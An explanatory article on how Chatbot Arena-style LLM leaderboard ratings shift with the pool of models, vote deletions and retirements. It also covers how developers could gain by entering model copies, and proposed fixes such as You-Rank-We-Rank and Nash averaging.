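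Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, began with online Elo. According to *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, a 2024 blog post, the site showed that processing the matches in reverse order changed the ratings substantially. The operators first dealt with this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times. In December 2023, they announced in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that they were switching to a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once. They had the full vote history and expected most models to stay the same, so they had no reason to give recent matches more weight. Ties count as half a win and half a loss. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research paper about the site, also describes using the Bradley-Terry model. People still call the ratings Elo scores because the site converts them to the Elo scale.

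Fitting all the votes together removes the effect of match order, but the ratings still depend on the pool. Under online Elo, a vote on a match between B and C immediately changes only their two ratings, whereas in a joint fit it can also change A's rating by changing the estimated strength of A's opponents. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that deleting one model and all its matches can reorder the remaining models.

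### Comparing ratings across dates

The votes determine only the gaps between ratings, so whoever fits the model has to choose where zero is. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set one model's strength to zero, while Hays and colleagues suggest making the strengths add up to zero.

The choice of reference point matters when someone compares ratings from different dates. Suppose three models have ratings of 100, 0 and −100, and the leaderboard keeps the average at zero. If a model 200 points stronger than the leader joins, resetting the average to zero lowers the original models' ratings to 25, −75 and −175, even if the gaps between them stay the same. Fixing one model's rating prevents this drop, though the other models' distances from it can still change when the pool does.

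Comparing Arena scores from separate fits can be misleading because the votes and the pool of models differ. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo led the site's published table with 1,217 points. An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source rating code, fits a later set of votes and puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124. The lower score does not show that the best model of 2025 was weaker than the best model of 2023.

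Rating old and new models in one fit puts them on a common scale, but models that were never matched directly are compared only through chains of shared opponents. Those comparisons rely entirely on the assumption that odds multiply along each chain. They also assume that voters and their questions stayed much the same, and a change in either could shift the comparisons even if the pool of models did not change.

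In 2023, Arena rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1,201 and the June version at 1,152, which implies that users would prefer the older one about 57 per cent of the time. But Arena had retired the March version when the June version replaced it, so the older version had never faced the models that arrived afterwards. LMSYS, which ran Arena, offered three possible explanations for the gap: the users or their questions had changed, the missing matches made the comparison unfair, or people really did prefer the older version. It then put the March version back on the site, where it could meet both the June version and the newer models. The March version was still performing well after about 1,000 new votes, which counts against the first two explanations.

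## How far real leaderboards move when models come and go

Arena has published large sets of its votes, so outsiders can delete a model's votes and refit the ratings to measure how much the rankings depend on the comparison pool. Most models move a few places at most, and some of that movement is due to chance.

### Deleting a model or a whole family

Fleisig and colleagues ran such tests on 55 models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data contain 106,134 votes from June to August 2024. Fleisig's team first deleted whole families, such as all the Claude models. For each remaining model, they looked for the families whose presence raised and lowered its rank the most, counting places only among models outside the deleted family. At most, these families moved models one to four places in either direction.

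The Claude family had the largest effect on more models than any other family did, probably because it appeared in so many votes. Its strongest member appeared in 14,000 votes, compared with 10,000 for the next most frequent model. Some models also rank higher when the pool includes others from their own family. One Gemma variant, for example, gains two places.

For 42 per cent of the models, the presence of just one other model also raised their rank by at least one place. The presence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the most votes, raised six others by one to three places.

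Deleting a model also deletes thousands of votes, which alone can change a ranking. To control for this, Fleisig and colleagues deleted the same number of votes at random, five times for each model. For 38 per cent of models, another model's presence or absence made more difference than the random deletions. Among model families, the gains from ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R were larger than random deletion could produce.

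With only five random trials, deleting a model's votes would produce the biggest of the six moves up to one time in six, even if those votes were no different from any others. The researchers examined many combinations of models, so some of the 38 per cent may be due to chance.

Bakshi and colleagues offer a possible reason why most effects are small. Using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, they compared how pairs of models performed head-to-head with the results implied by their records against shared opponents. The two agreed closely on average for models from different developers, but differed for related models. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3 per cent implied by their records against other models.

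A strong model can therefore gain a little from having a weaker relative in the pool, which may have happened with Gemma. When Bakshi and colleagues adjusted the ratings for this pattern, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. But ratings that agree closely on average can still be wrong for individual pairs, and those errors can let a new opponent reverse the order of two models.

### Adding ten copies of a third model

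Fleisig and colleagues also measured the effect of adding models. For each target model, they searched for the other model whose copies would help the target most. They then added up to ten copies of that model, each with the same results against the existing models as the original. The most useful model to copy is one that usually loses to the target but beats the target's close rivals.

The best choice typically lifted the target by one to seven places, with an average of 2.74. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

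Adding ten copies to a pool of 55 models is a big change. An average model in these data appeared in about 3,900 votes, so ten copies of it would add about 39,000 votes, more than a third of the original total. The live site had about 300 models, and its text leaderboard had more than 5 million votes, so ten added models would have made up a much smaller share.

More votes on the same models would not solve the problem. The researchers resampled the data to between a quarter and twice its original size, with the copies' votes growing in proportion. The possible gains increased slightly as the data grew, as one would expect if they come from the choice of opponents and not from luck.

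### Which models are easy to move

How far a model can rise depends largely on the models just above it. In a regression on the gains from added copies, the two strongest predictors were the number of models rated up to 50 points higher and the gap to the next model up. When many models sit close above it, a small gain in rating can move a model up several places. A 50-point lead means winning only 57 per cent of the time, so 15 places on a crowded leaderboard may represent a modest difference in quality.

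The third predictor was how much a model's win rate varied between opponents. A model that does unusually well against certain opponents can gain more when the pool contains more of them. The number of relatives a model had in the pool made almost no difference. Together, the regression's 11 factors explained 56 per cent of the variation in gains, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers fitted and checked the regression on the same 55 models.

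### Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models

Fleisig and colleagues propose a change to the fit that limits the largest gains. The change is based on the Dowdall rule, which rewards the top places most heavily. Nauru uses this rule in its elections, and Kiribati uses the Borda count in some of its elections. Political scientists have documented parties in both countries nominating extra candidates to help a favourite, but the tactic seems to work much less well in Nauru.

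The proposed method, harmonic weighting, first ranks the models by their head-to-head records. A win by the model in position *r* then counts as

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

votes, where β sets the strength of the weighting. At β = 0 every win counts equally, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The next table shows the gains still possible from ten added copies at each setting. The last column, calculated from the reported rank correlations, estimates how many of the 1,485 pairs of models change order because of the weighting itself, before anyone adds a copy.

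| β | Largest gain (places) | Average gain (places) | Pairs reordered by the weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 110 |

The researchers prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but leaves the average gain about the same. 0.5 looks at least as good, because it reduces both the largest and the average gain and disturbs the original ranking less.

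The weighting also favours models that are already ahead. Suppose the models in first and second place have each won half their matches against each other. With β at 0.75, each win by the first counts as one vote and each win by the second as 0.625, so the fit treats an even record as a 62 per cent win rate for the first. This widens the gaps in the initial ranking, which may partly explain why copies affect it less.

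Harmonic weighting doesn't make scores independent of the pool either, because a model's position in the initial ranking depends on which other models are present. The plain Dowdall rule was about as unstable as the Borda count in *Vote'n'Rank*'s tests.

### Larger moves in smaller data sets

Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the most influential model in each of several sets of comparisons and deleted it. Their main data set has 57,477 earlier Arena votes on 64 models. They also used votes from Arena's sites for images and web development, a set of Arena comparisons judged by AI, and MT-Bench, in which expert annotators compared six models on 80 prepared questions.

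| Data | Share of votes deleted | Models that moved | Biggest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Arena, AI judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | – |

The change on Arena was smaller than the number of models that moved suggests. The reported rank correlation implies that about 29 (1.5 per cent) of the 1,953 pairs of remaining models changed order. A model that moves ten places accounts for at least ten of those changes.

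The ten-place move is still much bigger than those Fleisig and colleagues found when they deleted models. One likely reason is that the average model in this older set had only about 1,800 votes, less than half as many as in theirs. With fewer votes, ratings are less certain, and any deletion is more likely to change the order by chance. Oyarhoseini and colleagues did not also try deleting the same number of votes at random for comparison, so their figures combine the effect of changing the pool with the effect of losing data.

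Deleting thirty random votes without removing a model hardly affected the ranking, while deleting thirty votes chosen to do the most damage reversed the order of about six pairs of models. Removing the most influential model reversed about 29 pairs but took away roughly 3,560 votes, so the carefully chosen votes did much more damage per vote. Leaderboards are unlikely to lose exactly those votes by accident, but they routinely retire models.

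### First place decided by two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched the same 57,477 votes for a small set whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another in first place. Both votes were losses by the second-placed version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

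Such upsets have an unusually large influence because the fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Suppose the ratings give a model a 95 per cent chance of beating an opponent, but it loses. Deleting that vote reduces its expected wins by 0.95 and leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its rating must rise. Deleting a loss to an equally rated opponent would reduce its expected wins by only 0.5.

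Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. They could not test every possible set of votes because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to delete just 57. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed first place in the same data by deleting five votes, which shows that this kind of search can miss a smaller set that changes the ranking.

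Tamara Broderick, the senior author, says in MIT News' *Study* that many of the influential votes looked like user errors, perhaps from a wrong click or inattention. She warns against assuming that a model whose first place depends on two or three votes will consistently beat its rivals in real use.

MT-Bench was much harder to change. It took deleting 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.7 per cent) in its human-judged version. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-Bench uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The annotators are probably not the main reason, because the AI-judged version also took 40 deletions out of 2,400 (1.7 per cent). MT-Bench also has only six models, so the gap between first and second place may be wider.

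All of these tests keep the same pool, so they measure how thin the margins are, not how much the ranking depends on other models. If two votes can decide first place, deleting a model with thousands of votes can easily change the leader, even if that model has no special effect on the others. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1 per cent of the Arena votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials.

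### Reading a one-place move

Arena gives each rating a confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty from a limited number of votes. It has also published ranks based on these intervals, where a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own.

Suppose three models have ratings of 1,210, 1,204 and 1,180, each with an interval of 10 points either way. The first two intervals overlap, so those models tie for first. The third model's interval ends at 1,190, below both other intervals, so it ranks third. If adding a new model raised the second model's rating to 1,212, the second model would top a list sorted by rating but still tie for first in rank. This change wouldn't matter, because the votes never established which of the two was better.

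Allowing ties does not make the ranks completely stable, because a small change can still make two intervals overlap or stop overlapping. On the Arena data, Huang and colleagues needed 29 deletions instead of 2 to change which models shared first place.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted a reversal only if the interval of the model that moved ahead ended up entirely above the other model's. Across their data sets, such a reversal took about 13 times as many vote changes as an ordinary one. For 22nd place on Arena, it took 19 deletions instead of 2.

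A one-place move between models with overlapping intervals is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, whether new votes or a new model caused it. A reversal between models with clearly separate intervals would be much stronger evidence that the pool had distorted the ranking. The published counts of places moved do not distinguish between these cases, so they probably overstate how often a new model changes a conclusion that the votes had supported.

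Confidence intervals, however, don't include the effect of the pool, and they shrink as votes accumulate. On a leaderboard with millions of votes, a shift of a few points caused by the choice of opponents could be larger than the interval without reflecting any difference in quality. Such a shift could also decide first place, since the top model on Arena in late 2026 led by only seven points, which corresponds to winning 51 per cent of matches against the runner-up.

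### Retired models on the live site

When Arena retires a model, it normally stops showing that model to users but keeps its old votes in the fit, so those votes still affect the ratings of its former opponents. The deletion experiments, by contrast, remove the votes as well.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this practice using about 2 million Arena votes and records of 243 public models from January 2024 to April 2025. Researchers at Cohere, whose own models Arena rated, led the study. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80 per cent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 per cent of models that outsiders can download.

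Retiring a model can distort ratings if users' questions change afterwards. In one of the study's simulations, model B beats model D 90 per cent of the time on one type of task but only 20 per cent of the time on another. If D stays on the site until the two types are equally common, B's overall win rate against it is 55 per cent. If D is retired while nearly all the questions are of the first type, B's win rate stays close to 90 per cent, and its rating still benefits from an advantage that it would no longer have.

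The full simulation had four models and 2,000 matches, and the tasks shifted from the first type to the second halfway through. Retiring D at that point raised B and C in the ranking and lowered A and D. This happened because the pool shrank and the questions also changed. If the questions had stayed the same, the old matches would still have been a fair guide.

Retirement also makes comparisons between older and newer models less certain, because it lengthens the chains of shared opponents that connect them, and each link adds error. If each link has a standard error of 10 points and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has a standard error of 20. In the study's second simulation, with seven models, the bottom four came out in the wrong order when only some pairs could meet, but the order was correct when all pairs could.

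These simulations show how retirements could affect Arena's rankings, but they don't measure the effects of actual retirements. The study also does not show that Arena's models have split into unconnected groups. A complete split seems unlikely as long as each new model is compared with many of those already on the site, but some chains of comparisons between old and new models may be long.

### Arena's reply

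The study also criticized uneven sampling and private testing, in which developers try unreleased variants on the site and publish only the one they choose. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the findings and accepts some of the recommendations.

| Subject | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | LMArena's reply |
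|---|---|---|
| Retired models | Arena retired most of them without notice | It will explain retirements better and mark retired models |
| Sampling | Some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches; Reka's peak was 3.3% | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience |
| Share of the data | Proprietary models received 61.4% | Open models accounted for 40.9% |
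| Access to private testing | Only a few developers knew they could test many variants | Any developer can, if there is capacity, and the testing policy has been public since March 2024 |
| Gain from choosing the best variant | A simulation gave gains of 50 to 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
| Entering the same model twice | The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069 | The confidence intervals overlap |
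| Training on Arena data | It more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not the live site |

The disagreement over shares of the data is mostly about which models count as open source. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent for open-source models because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but which the study doesn't count as fully open source. In the published study, the share is 29.7 per cent for those models and 8.9 per cent for fully open ones. The total of 38.6 per cent is close to LMArena's own figure.

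LMArena has the better argument about the simulated gain from private testing, because the size of that gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ, and the researchers chose that spread. The study also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Still, even LMArena's estimate of 11 points would be enough to change first place when the leader is seven points ahead, at least until new votes correct the ranking.

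The experiment with identical entries supports both sides. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the same Cohere model, entered twice under different names, received scores 17 points apart. Each score had an interval of roughly 20 points either way, so LMArena is right that the difference is consistent with chance. But four other models ranked between the two entries. Chance alone moved one model about as far as the largest shift Fleisig and colleagues found from deleting a model family, although on a different leaderboard and probably with fewer votes.

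The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlap slightly. But if these are 95 per cent intervals with independent errors, two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3 per cent of the time. So overlapping intervals are a reason for caution, but not proof that two models are equal.

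LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly, but did not otherwise respond to the argument that retirements distort the ratings. It also planned to state explicitly that every developer may privately test several variants. If a developer tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

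## Whether developers gain by entering copies, and rules that limit the gain

Developers can change the comparison pool by entering more models. A slightly weaker copy can give a model easy wins, an identical copy can score higher because of chance variation in the votes, and developers can use copies of a third model to exploit disagreement among users. A rule that prevents one of these tactics may not prevent the others.

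### Easy wins from weaker copies

Suppose a rival beats a developer's model on seven of ten tasks. With only those two models in the pool, the rival's mean win rate is 70 per cent and the developer's is 30 per cent. The developer then enters copies that score slightly below the original on every task but still beat the rival on the three tasks the original wins.

| Copies entered | Developer's model | Rival |
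|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 77% | 70% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% |

The original beats each copy on all ten tasks, whereas the rival beats it on only seven, so every copy helps the original more. If the rival wins a share *p* of the tasks, *k* copies are enough to overtake it when

$$p < \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

Nine copies would therefore overcome a rival that wins 90 per cent of the tasks. Only a rival that wins every task is safe.

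The copies have to be at least slightly weaker than the original. An exact copy ties with the original on every task, and each tie counts as half a win, so in this example no number of exact copies would lift the developer's model above 50 per cent.

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* describes how a developer could move a model to the top of a ranking by entering many near-copies of it, each with one wrong sentence added on every test. The paper describes deliberate use of this trick as unlikely, but ordinary releases can have the same effect because developers often publish a model in several sizes, and the larger ones tend to be better at everything.

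The paper found an example in HELM, which then had 37 models. The top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, traded places depending on whether the pool included Cohere Medium, a smaller relative of Cohere XXL. The researchers also found that HELM could not reliably identify the best model, so the lead was already uncertain.

### Better luck from identical copies

On a voting site, a slightly weaker copy gives the original few easy wins, because users prefer the copy nearly half the time. Hays and colleagues show that developers can still gain from copying for another reason, assuming that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, all users have the same tastes and every pair of models gets the same number of votes.

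A copy collects its own votes, so chance can push its rating above or below the original's, and the developer can cite whichever entry scores higher. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of first place. A developer that adds one copy has two chances in eleven, or 18 per cent, and one that has ten entries while the others have one each has a 53 per cent chance.

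The copy also competes with the other models, and the new votes slightly change all the fitted ratings. This "new competitor" effect can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that it is small when there are many votes and many models, so the extra chance at first place usually decides whether copying helps. Copying then helps if the model has a real chance of first place on a leaderboard its developer cares about, such as the one for open-weight models, and the developer isn't already certain to win. Copying a model with no real chance gains nothing, because the copy is equally weak.

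An absolute score, which doesn't depend on the pool, would stop the weaker copies in the HELM example from changing other models' scores. It would not prevent the lottery ticket effect, which comes from noise. If a model's answers vary from run to run, its developer could enter it in a fixed exam five times and advertise the best result.

### How many places a copy is worth

Hays and colleagues estimated the gains by simulating votes for six of Arena's largest leaderboards, treating its published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They added between one and five copies of one model at a time and recorded the position of its best-placed entry. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy, and each further copy added a little less.

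The largest gains came on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. On these leaderboards, entering one copy raised certain models by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

More votes reduce the gain because they reduce the luck in each rating. After *N* votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard deviation of the chance error in an Elo-style rating is about 347/√*N* points. The better of two independent draws beats the average draw by about 0.56 standard deviations, so

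$$\text{average gain from one copy} \approx 0.56 \times \frac{347}{\sqrt{N}} \text{ points}$$

This is about 6 points after 1,000 votes, 3 after 4,000 and 0.6 after 100,000. Four times as many votes halve the gain.

At the time of the study, Arena's top model beat the 20th 58 per cent of the time, a difference of about 56 points, so adjacent models near the top were roughly three points apart. A gain of 6 points would move a model up about two places there, and more in the middle of the ranking, where scores are closer together. The best models gained little in the simulation, partly because a model that never falls below third can't rise by more than two places.

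The simulation gave each copy a full set of new votes. A real site has a limited supply of votes, so copies would take some away from other models and make every model's rating noisier.

Private testing similarly lets a developer choose the luckiest of several results, but before publication. In the simulation every copy is public, so requiring fresh votes after release would not remove the advantage.

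### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes developers commit to a favourite:

1. Each developer ranks its own entries from best to worst.
2. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, as it does now.
3. The site gives each entry the lowest rating found among that entry and those its developer placed above it.
4. The site ranks all the entries by these corrected ratings and uses a developer's own order to break ties between its entries.

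Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. By chance, one copy is rated 1,206 and the other 1,194, and the developer can't know in advance which will do better. The table shows the rating of the developer's better entry under three rules.

| Result of the vote | Current rule | Average the two if they contradict the developer | You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
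| Favourite gets 1,206, other copy 1,194 | 1,206 | 1,206 | 1,206 |
| Favourite gets 1,194, other copy 1,206 | 1,206 | 1,200 | 1,194 |
| Average of the two cases | 1,206 | 1,203 | 1,200 |

Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer's best result is always the favourite's own rating, so a second copy doesn't improve it. Averaging would remove only half of the gain. Hays and colleagues note that a related scheme at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which authors ranked their own papers, in effect uses the average.

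The site doesn't need to identify which entries are copies. This is an advantage because the site usually can't inspect a company's models, and a developer could disguise a copy with a few small changes.

### What the guarantee covers

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough votes per pair and enough models, a developer can gain at most a tiny amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. The proof keeps the assumptions about true Bradley-Terry strengths and equal votes, and also requires a limit on how far apart the models' strengths can be. They measure a developer's gain by its chances of first place on the leaderboards it values, so the proof doesn't directly limit a copy's effect on lower ranks, such as moving a model from 60th place to 55th.

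The paper's summary describes the possible gain as shrinking with the square root of the number of votes per pair. The proof needs more than that. It limits the new competitor effect to

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where *m* is the number of models, *s* is the number of votes per pair and *C* is a constant. More votes reduce only the second term. The first shrinks only as the pool grows, but $C_m$ also grows with the pool, at a rate of about $m^{3/4}$. Doubling the number of models would take about 2.8 times as many votes per pair to keep the second term level. Since the paper gives no value for the constants, the theorem can't tell Arena how much a developer could still gain there.

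In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing on average under You-Rank-We-Rank. On leaderboards with few votes, however, some models still rose by up to about two places because of the new competitor effect.

The rule can also make the ranking more accurate. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in any rating. In the simulations, it reduced the number of model pairs in the wrong order, often by many tens. The improvement persisted when developers made moderate mistakes and disappeared only when they misordered roughly as many pairs as there were models.

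Developers may not want to rank their models honestly, however. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open-weight model might win among open-weight models. If the company lists the closed model first, an unlucky rating for it will also lower the open-weight model's rating, so the company has a reason to reverse the order. An honest mistake can do more damage, because listing a very weak model first lowers the ratings of all the developer's other models to that model's level, however many votes they have.

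Hays and colleagues offer two variants to deal with this. One applies the developer's order only to models whose confidence intervals overlap, so clear evidence from voters overrides it. The other corrects each leaderboard separately. This removes the reason to rank dishonestly, but two models might then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

Neither variant stops a developer from entering a copy, waiting for its rating and, if the rating is low by chance, entering another copy at the top of its list. No entry above the newest copy limits its rating, so the developer could repeat this until a copy did well. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A site could require new entries to go below old ones, but then a genuinely better model could never rank above its predecessor.

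### When users have different tastes

Collecting more votes doesn't remove the gain from entering a copy if that gain comes from disagreement among users. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for Bradley-Terry fits to the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. The alternatives compared in that data are usually single answers rather than whole models.

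In their example, 40 per cent of people tend to prefer A, then B, then C. Another 30 per cent tend to prefer C, then A, then B, and the last 30 per cent tend to prefer B, then C, then A. The table shows the resulting win rates and each option's total wins if every pair meets once per round.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Wins per round | Wins with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
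| A | – | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| B | 0.36 | – | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | – | 0.91 | 1.41 |

A leads at first, but adding an exact copy of C puts B ahead, because B usually beats C and A usually loses to it. The percentages are exact, so more votes would leave B in front. You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't change the result either, because the two copies of C get identical ratings and there is nothing to correct.

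With copies of C in the pool, B ranks first. Copies of third-party models can therefore matter more to a developer than copies of its own, as in the experiment that added ten copies of third-party models to Arena's data. An exact copy of a developer's own model helps it catch only rivals it already beats head to head. C beats A 55 per cent of the time, so four extra copies of C would put C above A, but they would put B even further ahead.

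The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a weakness inherited from the Borda count, one that arises especially naturally in language-model data because many sampled answers say the same thing in slightly different words.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving similar answers less weight. They represent each answer as a point in a space, with similar answers close together, and weight it by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. A near-copy and the original therefore split most of the region that the original had alone. In an example with three answers on a square, one answer in a corner has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two answers lose only a little.

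They prove that the effect of a copy on the fitted scores then shrinks toward zero as the copy gets closer to the original. The proof assumes that the data reflect the true win rates and that people value similar answers similarly. In a small test, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play the part of readers who cared about food, art or romance. With the standard fit, romance scored highest until the researchers added near-copies, and then art did. The scores hardly changed with the weighted fit. The researchers built this case to show the problem and make no claim about how common it is.

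The method would be harder to use on a leaderboard, because someone would have to measure how similar two models are. They could compare the models' answers to the same prompts, but a developer could change a copy's style just enough to make it look different.

Copies can also fill the top places with models that suit the same people. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues imagine that 60 per cent of users rank six models from A to F and the other 40 per cent rank them from F to A. A Bradley-Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three are the minority's least favourite models. The researchers want a top *k* for which no more than one user in *k* prefers some excluded model to everything on the list. Adding a second copy of A to the top three would not help meet that requirement for the minority. The proven guarantee for a single list is weak because it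 allows about 16 times the target share. For a top ten, that is about 160 per cent of users, so the guarantee rules nothing out, although the method did much better than this in tests based on Arena's data.

### Nash averaging

Game theory offers rules under which adding exact copies of a model makes no difference to the ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed one called Nash averaging. It uses a game in which two players each pick a model for a match without knowing the other's pick, and may pick at random with any probabilities they like. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing their own probabilities. Nash averaging finds the equilibrium and rates each model by its expected result against an opponent picked with the equilibrium probabilities. It measures results in log-odds, so 0 means an even match.

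Suppose three models beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, and each wins 99 per cent of its favourable matches. The equilibrium is to pick each model a third of the time. Now suppose someone enters a duplicate of scissors.

| Model | Average win rate, three models | Average win rate, with the duplicate | Nash average, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 66% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 34% | 0 |
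| Scissors | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Duplicate scissors | – | 50% | 0 |

Adding a copy of scissors raises rock's average win rate because rock now has two scissors to beat. In the equilibrium, the two scissors share the one-third probability that the single scissors had before, so rock still faces scissors a third of the time. Any split of that third gives an equilibrium, and Nash averaging uses the most even one.

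Such cycles occur among AI systems. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one involving two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second in 70 per cent of games, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent.

Nash averaging also prevents developers from gaining by entering slightly weaker copies. If the original does better than the copy against every opponent, neither player would ever pick the copy, so it has no effect on the ratings.

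A method that ignores copies can still change how it ranks two models when a different model enters the pool. Suppose A beats every other model, so both players always pick it. B wins 40 per cent of its matches against A and C wins 30 per cent, so B ranks ahead of C. Then D enters and beats every other model. The players switch to D, and the ratings now depend only on results against D. If B wins 10 per cent of those matches and C wins 20 per cent, C moves ahead of B.

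The lottery ticket effect also remains under Nash averaging. When votes are limited, two identical models have slightly different records, so the method would treat them as different models.

### Ties and sudden jumps

Every model that the players pick with some probability gets the same Nash average, so the method itself produces ties at the top. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents (including a human baseline) on 54 Atari games. One player picked among the agents, and the other picked the games that were hardest for them. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers took this as a sign that AI had not yet surpassed people on Atari and that the collection contained too many games suited to the programs. The tie is weak evidence for that, because agents in the equilibrium get equal scores even if some win far more games on average. The researchers also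 rescaled each game by the lowest and highest scores in the pool, so a newcomer with a record score could have changed the results.

Small changes in the results can cause large jumps. In another example from the paper, the first of three models beats the second, and the second beats the third, each about 82 per cent of the time, while the first and third are almost evenly matched.

| Third model's win rate against the first | Nash averages (first, second, third) | Average win rates (first, second, third) |
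|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0, 0, 0 | 66%, 50%, 34% |
| 49.5% | 0, −1.51, −0.02 | 66%, 50%, 34% |

The second model drops from joint first to a distant last because the win rate between the other two changes by one point. As long as the third model has an edge over the first, the players sometimes pick the second, because it beats the third. Once that edge is gone, they always pick the first, which usually beats the second. With 100 votes on a pair, chance typically moves a win rate by about five points, so it could easily cause a drop like this.

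Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps and add that the method takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) develops the point about control. If repeating a task has no effect, an evaluator cannot make an important task count twice. The method may also judge systems on only a few tasks when results for many more are available. The paper therefore leaves out rules that ignore repeated tasks.

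### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two-sided contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with more players, whose interests may be partly shared. It describes a voting site as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a prompt, perhaps one that separates the models well. A rule for such a game can also protect against people who submit the same prompt many times because their favourite model answers it well.

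The method uses a hypothetical mediator who draws two models and a prompt together from a known probability distribution. The arrangement is stable if no player would gain, on average, by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. A model's deviation rating is the average change in a player's result if the player always chooses that model. In a stable arrangement, this rating is zero or negative.

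There are usually many stable arrangements, so an algorithm settles on one set of ratings by making the highest rating as low as possible, fixing the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeating this with the rest. Marris and colleagues prove that these ratings are unique and that exact copies of a model or prompt don't change them. A model that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

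Real copies are rarely exact. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested game-theoretic ratings of this kind by adding up to 1,000 nearly identical prompts chosen to distort the results. The game-theoretic rankings changed only gradually, while Elo ratings became increasingly skewed. The judge was a language model that may have favoured Google's Gemini models, so the test is better evidence about stability than about which model was best. The paper also treats models with almost equal ratings as tied, and ties remain common under these methods.

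A site that adopted deviation ratings would have trouble explaining them to its users. Anyone can check a win rate by counting wins, but checking even one deviation rating means solving a series of optimisation problems over every combination in the three-player game. With 50 models and 500 prompts, there are 1.25 million combinations. A developer whose model fell three places would find it hard to learn which results caused the drop.

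## Whether acceptable risk may depend on what others release

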